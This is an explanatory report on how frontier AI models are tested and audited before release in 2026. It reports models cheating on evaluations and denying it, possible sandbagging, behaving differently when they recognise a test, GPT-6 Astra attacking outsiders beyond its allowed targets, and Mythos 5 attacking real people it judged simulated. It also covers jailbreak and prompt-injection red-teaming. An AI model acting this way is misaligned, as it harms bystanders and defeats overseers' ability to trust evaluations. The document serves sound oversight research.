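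A second objection is that scores from different companies are not directly comparable, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln p add up to 120 for each. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, the first scores 1.0 and the second 0.8. On OpenAI's scale, that is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and a model with advanced hacking skills.

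Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens easily solves this problem. Agreeing on which text to test with is harder. OpenAI can't give its private code to competitors, and a public test set might end up in a developer's training data. Testing with code may also overstate recent models' abilities because developers now train them on more of it, though Ivanov got much the same result with web pages as with code.

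Developers might also cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making it less capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of any particular danger. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A low score doesn't show whether a model will help a criminal or follow instructions, either. A perplexity limit wouldn't have caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was its behaviour. The measure is therefore better for deciding when a model needs closer study than whether it is ready for release.

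On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He said he was eager to work on shared measures.

The companies would still have to agree on what a developer must achieve before going past a limit. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal also left open what the safety milestone would be, how to measure it and who would verify it. If all developers stopped at 0.7, they would therefore have no agreed way to decide when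 to resume.

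## Testing a model before release, and how the tests go wrong

Developers do most of the testing of whether a model meets the standard set by the developer or a regulator. They give part of it to outsiders, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that publishes many of its results.

### Choosing the version to test

A new model exists in several versions, and testers need different versions for different questions. The developer saves snapshots, called checkpoints, throughout training, and may also have a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse requests. Customers get a version that has learned to refuse, usually with filters and monitoring around it.

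| Kind of test | What testers should normally use | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | The bare model, without refusals or filters | What could it do if the safeguards failed? |
| Safeguards | The model and its safeguards together | How hard is it to get past them? |
| Behaviour | The trained model, often with filters off | What harmful things does it do unasked? |
| Effects on users | The whole product | Does it harm the people who use it? |

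Suppose testers ask the customer version of a model for dangerous help 100 times and it refuses every time. They have evidence that it tends to refuse such requests, but they don't know whether it could have given the help. If somebody later finds a way past the refusals, the developer won't know how much danger that creates. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer can make a system look less dangerous than it is by reporting only results with the safeguards on.

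The opposite mistake is to treat a result for the bare model as a description of the product. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, could break into a well-protected simulated network. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model on sale had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. That is a fair reply about what an ordinary customer can do, but AISI's result is just as worrying if the safeguards fail.

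### Drawing out the model's best performance

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself using software tools. Elicitation for an agent means giving it suitable tools and enough computing time, which testers usually measure in tokens.

When AISI tried seven sets of tasks with different computing budgets, extra computing time raised success rates by up to 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Newer models gained the most. A fixed budget can therefore make every model look weaker than it is and hide some of the progress from one model to the next.

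Testers also have to check why a model failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test records, in which the institute looked for refusals and faulty tools as well as real failures. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, refuses ten and fails five because a tool crashes. Its score is 60%, but it solved 71% of the tasks it attempted with working tools.

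Elicitation takes skilled engineers, who write and repair the software around the model and try different instructions. Some also train the model further on the dangerous task, which Charnock and colleagues say gives a more reliable upper limit on its ability. This training is particularly useful if a model might be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose.

Nobody can prove that elicitation is complete. A developer can only show that more money, better tools and further training stopped making a difference. In AISI's longest hacking tests in spring 2026, models' results were still improving at the largest budget AISI tried.

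### Testing for dangerous abilities: hacking

The simplest hacking tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of characters. Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld because of its hacking skills, solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

But a real attacker has to combine many such skills, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared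 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. With samples this small, two equally good Mythos Preview checkpoints would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI had better evidence of improvement from a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint finished in three of ten attempts and no model had finished before.

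A single success proves that a model can do something under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. AISI tested Mythos Preview under easy conditions, with nobody defending the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

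AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this test is at least 78%.

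Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve attempts at that price would cost about $2,000, so building the test costs more than running it.

This result has several limitations. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team to respond to an attack. AISI had to turn off one standard set of Windows protections for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but said it didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team.

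Irregular, a security company, also tested GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, found that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that the same model beat a hardened network in every attempt that ran to completion. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's setup error may have made its test easier. Still, anyone who had cited Irregular's result as evidence that well-protected networks were safe from GPT-6 Astra would have had to reconsider in December, three months after OpenAI began releasing the model.

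### Testing for dangerous abilities: biology

Biology tests are slower because the most important question is whether a model helps a person do laboratory work. Written exams are quick, and by December 2025 AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from DSIT, the UK's science ministry. But these exams don't measure whether a model helps with laboratory work, because a person can know every step of a procedure and still contaminate the sample.

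*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

The trial found no sign that AI helped people complete the whole series, but so few people succeeded that it couldn't rule out a large effect. A rough calculation puts the true difference between nine percentage points in favour of the internet group and six in favour of the AI group. AI could therefore have almost doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to nearly 13%, without the trial detecting it.

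DSIT's press release also said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trial, since AI might help with individual tasks without enabling many people to complete all of them. But a developer would reach quite different conclusions about biological risk depending on which result it used.

Such trials require a laboratory, supervisors and months of planning. By the time researchers publish the results, developers have usually replaced the models tested. A reassuring result for mid-2025 models is therefore weak evidence about models from late 2026. A developer that wants to release a model next month can't wait for a new trial, so it has to rely on faster tests, such as written questions or experts judging the model's advice, which measure laboratory success only indirectly.

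### Attacking the safeguards

In the next tests, the safeguards are back on, and specialists called red-teamers try to get past them. One common measure is how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of forbidden request. According to DSIT, the time AISI's red-teamers needed rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

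A 40-fold improvement would turn ten minutes into almost seven hours. That might stop a curious teenager, but probably not a criminal group with a month to work on it. Passing this test shows that a particular team didn't succeed in a particular amount of time. After release, thousands of people may try, and only one of them needs to succeed and publish the method.

The number of hours an expert needs to jailbreak a system is also a poor guide to its safety if an attacker can leave a computer to do the work overnight. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

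Red-teamers should also test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a web page or document it will read. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra resisted these attacks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Prompt injection matters more as people give models access to their email and bank accounts, because a successful attack can then make the model take actions as well as produce text.

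### Testing how the model behaves

A model can be dangerous even if its user has no bad intentions. Behaviour tests check for deception, flattery and actions that go beyond the user's instructions. To test for flattery, researchers might give a model the same weak essay twice, once saying they are proud of it and once saying they dislike it, and compare the feedback. They need to vary the wording of their questions, because AISI found in 2026 that users' phrasing affects how much models flatter them.

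AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation, which Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the model had to solve a difficult hacking challenge after its earlier attempts had failed. The model seemed to have internet access, but its instructions listed only certain parts of a local network as targets. The researchers wanted to know whether it would try to solve the challenge with a supply-chain attack, which would mean attacking outsiders by inserting malicious code into public software that the target might use. Other AI models simulated the network and the people on it, so nothing real was at risk.

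The researchers ran each scenario five times with OpenAI's filters against hacking off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but it was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model had finished, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

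Clearer instructions reduced attacks on outsiders. In ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often, it attacked outsiders in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 when the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as a target was off limits. In those ten scenarios, Astra also asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The same automatic reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked. Astra had the higher attack rate but was also more likely to check with its user, who in real use might have said no.

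OpenAI, by contrast, found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised payments or getting around controls, in realistic browsing and office tasks. Both results could be right, because OpenAI tested fairly ordinary work, while AISI wrote scenarios to provoke one kind of misbehaviour and turned off the filters that should block it. OpenAI's results are more useful for predicting what most customers will see, and AISI's for judging what could happen when the model is stuck on a hard task.

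Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, offered a less comfortable explanation for why some kinds of misbehaviour had gone from common in GPT-5.6 to almost absent in Astra. He thought this looked like "papering over specific problems", according to the newsletter Transformer. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes a similar case. In simulated coding work, Astra did things users would strongly object to about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but milder problems were almost equally common in both models. This is suggestive, but the same pattern could appear if a developer had simply worked hardest on the worst problems.

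The same post cites an AISI figure of up to 12% for Astra's attacks on outsiders, well below 29.2%. A company with a 20% limit would have passed or failed Astra depending on which figure it used. The two figures may not be comparable, because AISI made its simulation more realistic after early testing.

Some behaviour tests only ask a model what it would do, which takes far fewer resources than a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows why relying on the answers is risky. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people during an AISI test in July, apparently after concluding that they were simulated. The researchers recreated the situation safely and gave the model more and more evidence that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model increasingly said, when asked directly, that an attack would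 harm someone and was off limits, but it attacked in every run when the researchers let it continue with its task.

The model still attacked in three of 25 runs when its working notes included an instruction not to. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would cause real harm. A developer therefore needs separate evidence of what a model does in the middle of a long task, even if the model gives good answers about right and wrong.

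Once researchers have written the scenarios, behaviour tests take fairly little human work to run, because AI models can play the other characters and grade the results. People still have to check the grading and look for unrealistic details. A clean result covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the researchers thought of. AISI based its scenarios on earlier incidents, and said that finding new kinds of failure was still "an urgent and open technical question".

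### Testing the effects on users

Tests of the finished product should include people who are unlike its developers. In June 2026, AISI published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. Its questions are based on how people actually ask, in five languages, and it covers both speech and text. A company that tested only in typed English might not notice that its voice assistant tells confused callers it is human.

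A chatbot's effect on vulnerable users is harder to test. A developer can't ethically give an untested chatbot to people in a suicidal crisis, so it asks clinicians to judge the chatbot's replies to difficult conversations, as OpenAI did in 2025. This takes up specialists' time. Clinicians can say whether the advice looks sound, but their reviews don't show whether it helps the people who receive it.

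Some harms also build up too slowly to appear in one conversation. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening and gradually stops seeing his friends. A clinician who read any one of the replies might find it kind and sensible. To detect the problem, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

Such a study can't fit into a few weeks before release. If it takes six months and the developer replaces its model every three, the results will always describe an old model. They would still be useful, because the reasons people come to depend on a chatbot probably don't change completely with each version. A developer could also run long studies continuously and use short tests to check whether a new model is more likely to encourage dependence. This would work only if the short tests predicted the long-term effects,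 which nobody can check until the long studies are finished.

### Writing the report

Developers usually publish their results in a document called a system card. A useful system card includes which version each team tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many times the team ran each test, how much computing time the model had and what went wrong. Without these details, "the model failed the hacking test" could mean that it refused once or that it failed 500 times with the best tools available.

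Writing this down takes little work compared with testing, but developers don't do it consistently. Ziosi and colleagues find that the use of model and system cards is uneven, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Even a detailed report can encourage too much confidence. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and revised it six days later, after it had begun releasing the model. According to the card's list of changes, the new version explained that seeing no failures in a test doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

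### A changing model and a short deadline

Testers who get a model too early may test a weaker version than the one customers will use. A company that had tested only the first of Mythos Preview's two checkpoints would have concluded that the model couldn't finish Cooling Tower, although a later version with the same name could. Readers can spot this problem only if the developer says which version it tested and what it changed afterwards.

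Developers often can't stop changing a model before testing begins, because testing finds faults that they have to change the model to repair. They could then rerun the most important tests on the final version, which would catch large changes in ability. These tests might miss smaller changes in behaviour, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, unless they happened to cover them.

If testers get the model late, they run out of time. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests, but usually can't design new ones, adapt their tools to the model or repeat tests that went wrong. A report may then say that testers found no dangerous ability, even though they had barely looked for one. If the report lists planned tests that nobody ran, that is one sign of this problem.

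The EU's guideline of at least 20 business days gives testers more time, but a model may change considerably during that period. Developers could reduce this problem by giving testers early checkpoints, so they can write their software and fix their mistakes, and then a short period with the final version. This wouldn't work as well if the final version had a new ability that needed a new test.

New tools can also make a model more capable after release, even if the developer never changes the model. Suppose testers find that a model can't plan a complicated purchase of chemicals because it loses track of its orders. A year later, another company connects the model to a database that tracks them. The original test result was accurate, but it no longer describes what people can do with the model.

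Testers can prepare for this by using the best tools available, leaving a safety margin and repeating tests when the developer adds an important tool. AISI said better software around the models, bigger budgets or a person guiding them could improve on the Zero Energy results. But testers can't try tools that nobody has invented yet, and a developer that has published a model's weights may never hear about the tools other people build for it.

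### Tests that become too easy

Researchers call a test saturated when a model gets nearly everything right, because the test can then no longer measure how capable the model is. AISI has a set of shorter hacking tasks that take a human expert up to about 12 hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest ones every time. AISI couldn't tell from this whether the model would manage a task that takes an expert 20 hours, or 200.

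AISI could get a measurable score only by limiting the models to 2.5 million tokens per task. It kept this limit so that it could compare new models with old ones, and acknowledged that the limit understated what the models could do. That is reasonable for studying trends, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the best estimate of its full ability, so it shouldn't use a score measured under this limit.

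Part of a test can also stay useful after the rest is saturated. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at attacking networks and at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. An average across all three skills would have hidden both the perfect scores and the one skill at which the models still often failed.

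The remedy is to build harder tests, but models can improve faster than testers can build them. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cybersecurity test, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart, about half the time AISI needed to build the test. AISI plans to improve Zero Energy by strengthening the test's defences and starting some attempts outside the network.

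If a model saturates a test for a dangerous ability and no harder test is ready, the cautious response is to assume that the model has the ability. The release then depends on the safeguards, so a developer could reasonably move its remaining testers to checking those.

### Cheating on tests

Models sometimes look for a shortcut instead of solving the task, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking a computer that isn't part of the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for this in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, which AISI took as a sign that the way a developer trains a model affects how often it cheats, as well as the model's ability.

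Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. In a test of dangerous abilities, this could cause a false alarm and delay the release of a harmless model. In a test of useful work, such as safety research, it could lead people to trust a model that can't do the job. A model that cheats by breaking into the testers' computers has failed the intended task, but the testers have learned something important about its hacking skills and behaviour.

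When asked, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading the reasoning they wrote while working isn't enough to catch cheating either, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. AISI therefore uses another AI model to search the test records for cheating, and people check the records behind AISI's published results. AISI accepts that this may miss some cases.

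Checking test records by hand is slow. If a test programme produces 500 records and each takes 15 minutes to read, one person needs 125 hours, or about three working weeks. Testers who have the model for only a week need a large team or must rely heavily on automatic checks. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an experienced evaluator.

### When a model recognises a test

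A model may behave better when it recognises a test. In 2025, researchers tracked how often an experimental OpenAI model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The rate rose from about 2% of test runs to 20.6% as training progressed. These figures count only what the model wrote, so it may have recognised tests more often.

By 2026, models were recognising tests often enough to make some results unusable. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of several experiments because it recognised the simulation too often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Claude models in the same experiments, and the researchers found no attacks by it. But they thought part of the improvement might have come from the model recognising that it was being tested, so they couldn't be sure how it would have acted if it had believed the situation was real.

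Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, since it may be more likely to harm victims it judges to be simulated. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of Astra's attacks on outsiders, and call it the main limitation of their results. If awareness did cause some of the attacks, 29.2% would be too high an estimate for Astra in real use. For Opus 5.5, the test rate would be too low. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

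The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, April 2026) described a method for producing test scenarios that none of the models involved could reliably tell apart from real use. Five months later, AISI was struggling to do the same with Astra in a different kind of test. Small mistakes can give a simulation away, so AISI had to instruct the AI model running its simulation to look for and correct them.

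Tests are also hard to disguise because an AI agent may be able to work out who is running them. In another AISI experiment, researchers put an agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was, but it still named the institute and identified one of the staff. Developers have an advantage because they can build tests from records of their customers' real requests, but those records won't include situations that have never come up, such as a first chance to steal the model's weights.

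Researchers can also look inside a model for patterns of activity that occur when it recognises a test or lies. This might reveal awareness that the model never writes down. It requires much deeper access than most outside testers get, and researchers still have to show that a pattern means what they think it means.

Until these methods improve, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models sometimes say this when it isn't true. Mythos 5 said it in July, when its targets were real people. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test is much weaker evidence, since users will mostly meet the model in situations it believes are real.

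## Who should check the developer's judgement

When a model behaves well in a test it has recognised as a test, experts may disagree about whether the result is reassuring or worthless. Someone has to settle such questions before the model is released, and so far the developer has nearly always done so. Four groups could check its judgement: its own safety staff and board, outside evaluators it hires, evaluators who work inside the company, and government institutes. The table compares them roughly.

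| Who checks | Independence from the developer | Skill | Access | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff and board | Low | High among staff, mixed on boards | Nearly everything | Yes, if managers or the board agree |
| Hired evaluators | Moderate | High in their specialities | Usually a model and some documents, often for days | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Moderate | High, but the teams are small | Internal systems, documents and some staff | None |
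| US and UK institutes | High | High, especially on security | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | None |

The people who know the most about a model are the least independent of its developer, and outsiders can't stop a release. Outsiders have influence only if the company listens to them or worries about what they will publish.

### The company's own staff and board

Safety staff can study a model long before anyone else, but they work for the people they may need to overrule. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, but it had earlier released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its own experts' unease.

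A board can overrule managers, and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a Safety and Security Committee for this kind of oversight. State attorneys general secured commitments about safety decisions when OpenAI restructured. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes these decisions as the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control, and argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for the Hugging Face break-in, including how soon staff resumed work with the same models.

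Directors usually learn about a model from the managers they are supposed to check. A committee that can stop a release won't do so if nobody tells its members about a problem. Outside evaluators could help by reporting directly to the committee.

### Evaluators the company hires

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, with outside teams using their own methods. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it said that the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates.

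Evaluators can criticise a developer even when they rely on its cooperation. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR examined the argument with the help of unpublished material and concluded, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim. That doesn't mean METR found the risk to be high, but someone who read only Anthropic's report wouldn't have known that experts with more evidence were unconvinced.

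Developers often review these reports before publication. METR (2025) said that OpenAI's review of a post about its open-weight gpt-oss models didn't change the conclusions. However, OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft, because it considered the draft confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded to its advice on setting clear danger thresholds, so readers lost some evidence about whether the advice had made a difference.

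### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. He wanted them to check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI had already tried a limited form of outside review. For three weeks in July and August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher studying how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's computers. They found several flaws and gave the company a 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't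 disclose those cuts on their own.

Anthropic offered METR better terms in October. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

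Anthropic's employees can talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can demand cuts in narrow categories set in advance, but METR can publicly say whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

Only METR has this much freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also has a middle tier, in which evaluators can publish without approval but have less access than METR.

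OpenAI's agreements with four groups, announced on 16 November, have more restrictive terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

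Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access, due to begin in early December, is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public can't learn about a model's dangers from Transluce's public report before the model is released. But the foundation's safety committee will get the complete report, and Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly.

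Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help an evaluator find blind spots. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, so an employee with a complaint about her manager might well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

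In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but says the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Judging by the published terms, he is right. Still, six weeks of restricted access can reveal things that a week of outside testing can't, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Government institutes

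The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and reached others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It has reported more than 40 evaluations, for which developers give it models with reduced safeguards.

CAISI can have some influence on a release but can't block it. OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 after American officials found problems, but a company that disagreed with CAISI's findings could launch on schedule.

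The UK's AISI has a similar role. It tests models before release by agreement with developers, but no British law lets it block a release. Public money gives it an advantage. It spent five months working on the Zero Energy network, and few private evaluators could spend that long on a test before having a model to try it on. The British and American institutes can also work together. They ran their first joint pre-release test in 2024, on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

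### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it might be embarrassed but would face no legal penalty.

Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also links its programme to the accord, and says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme meets this commitment. But he worries that OpenAI may be quietly replacing Altman's stronger promise with this commitment, because it cited the accord and didn't mention the promise.

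The accord could make a board committee more useful by giving it an auditor to question. But if the company chooses the auditor and the directors, it could comply with the accord by picking people who are unlikely to object to a launch.

### What an evaluator can conclude

Suppose a company claims that its new model can't break into a well-protected network by itself, and an evaluator has a week to check. The conclusions she can draw depend on her access, which Charnock and colleagues divide into three levels.

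At the lowest level of access, AL1, an outside evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers, but gets little other information. If the model fails a task in all 100 attempts, she can estimate by the rule of three that its success rate with her tools is below about 3%. She can't tell whether the model was underperforming on purpose, or whether the developer's engineers got better results with better tools.

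AL2 adds substantial information about the model and a limited view of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gave to different answers. An evaluator might find that the model had a real chance of choosing the correct next step on every attempt but never happened to choose it. That would be a reason to doubt the company's claim, even though the model failed every time.

At AL3, she can see the model's internal activity, train the model further and read comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it. If the model still fails after extra training in hacking, and she finds no sign that it is holding back, she has much better evidence that it lacks the ability. If it now succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, she knows the company was wrong.

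Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for still larger changes or when a release depends on the results. But developers may misjudge how large a change is, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

Deeper access also creates risks. Evaluators might be able to work out a model's size from its probabilities, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and escorts, although these take up employees' time.

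Even an evaluator with AL3 access may have examined only one model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and decision-making. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on what the company says and mainly covers a particular system. The evaluator in the example might have to trust that the model she tested is the one customers will get. At AAL-2, auditors see more unpublished information, depend less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception, such as a company hiding a more dangerous model from them.

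Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best auditing that existed in January 2026. They recommended it for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than most earlier outside tests were. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so an auditor can't rule out that a determined company has fooled her.

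### When the developer pays and chooses

Evaluators who want more work have a reason to please the developer that hires them. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

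Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. This removes one conflict of interest, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's permission to return in 2027. An evaluator can depend on access as much as on fees, especially if its reputation comes from seeing what others can't.

Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like ordinary contract work. Such work may be very useful to OpenAI's engineers, but it is a weak basis for telling the public that a model is safe.

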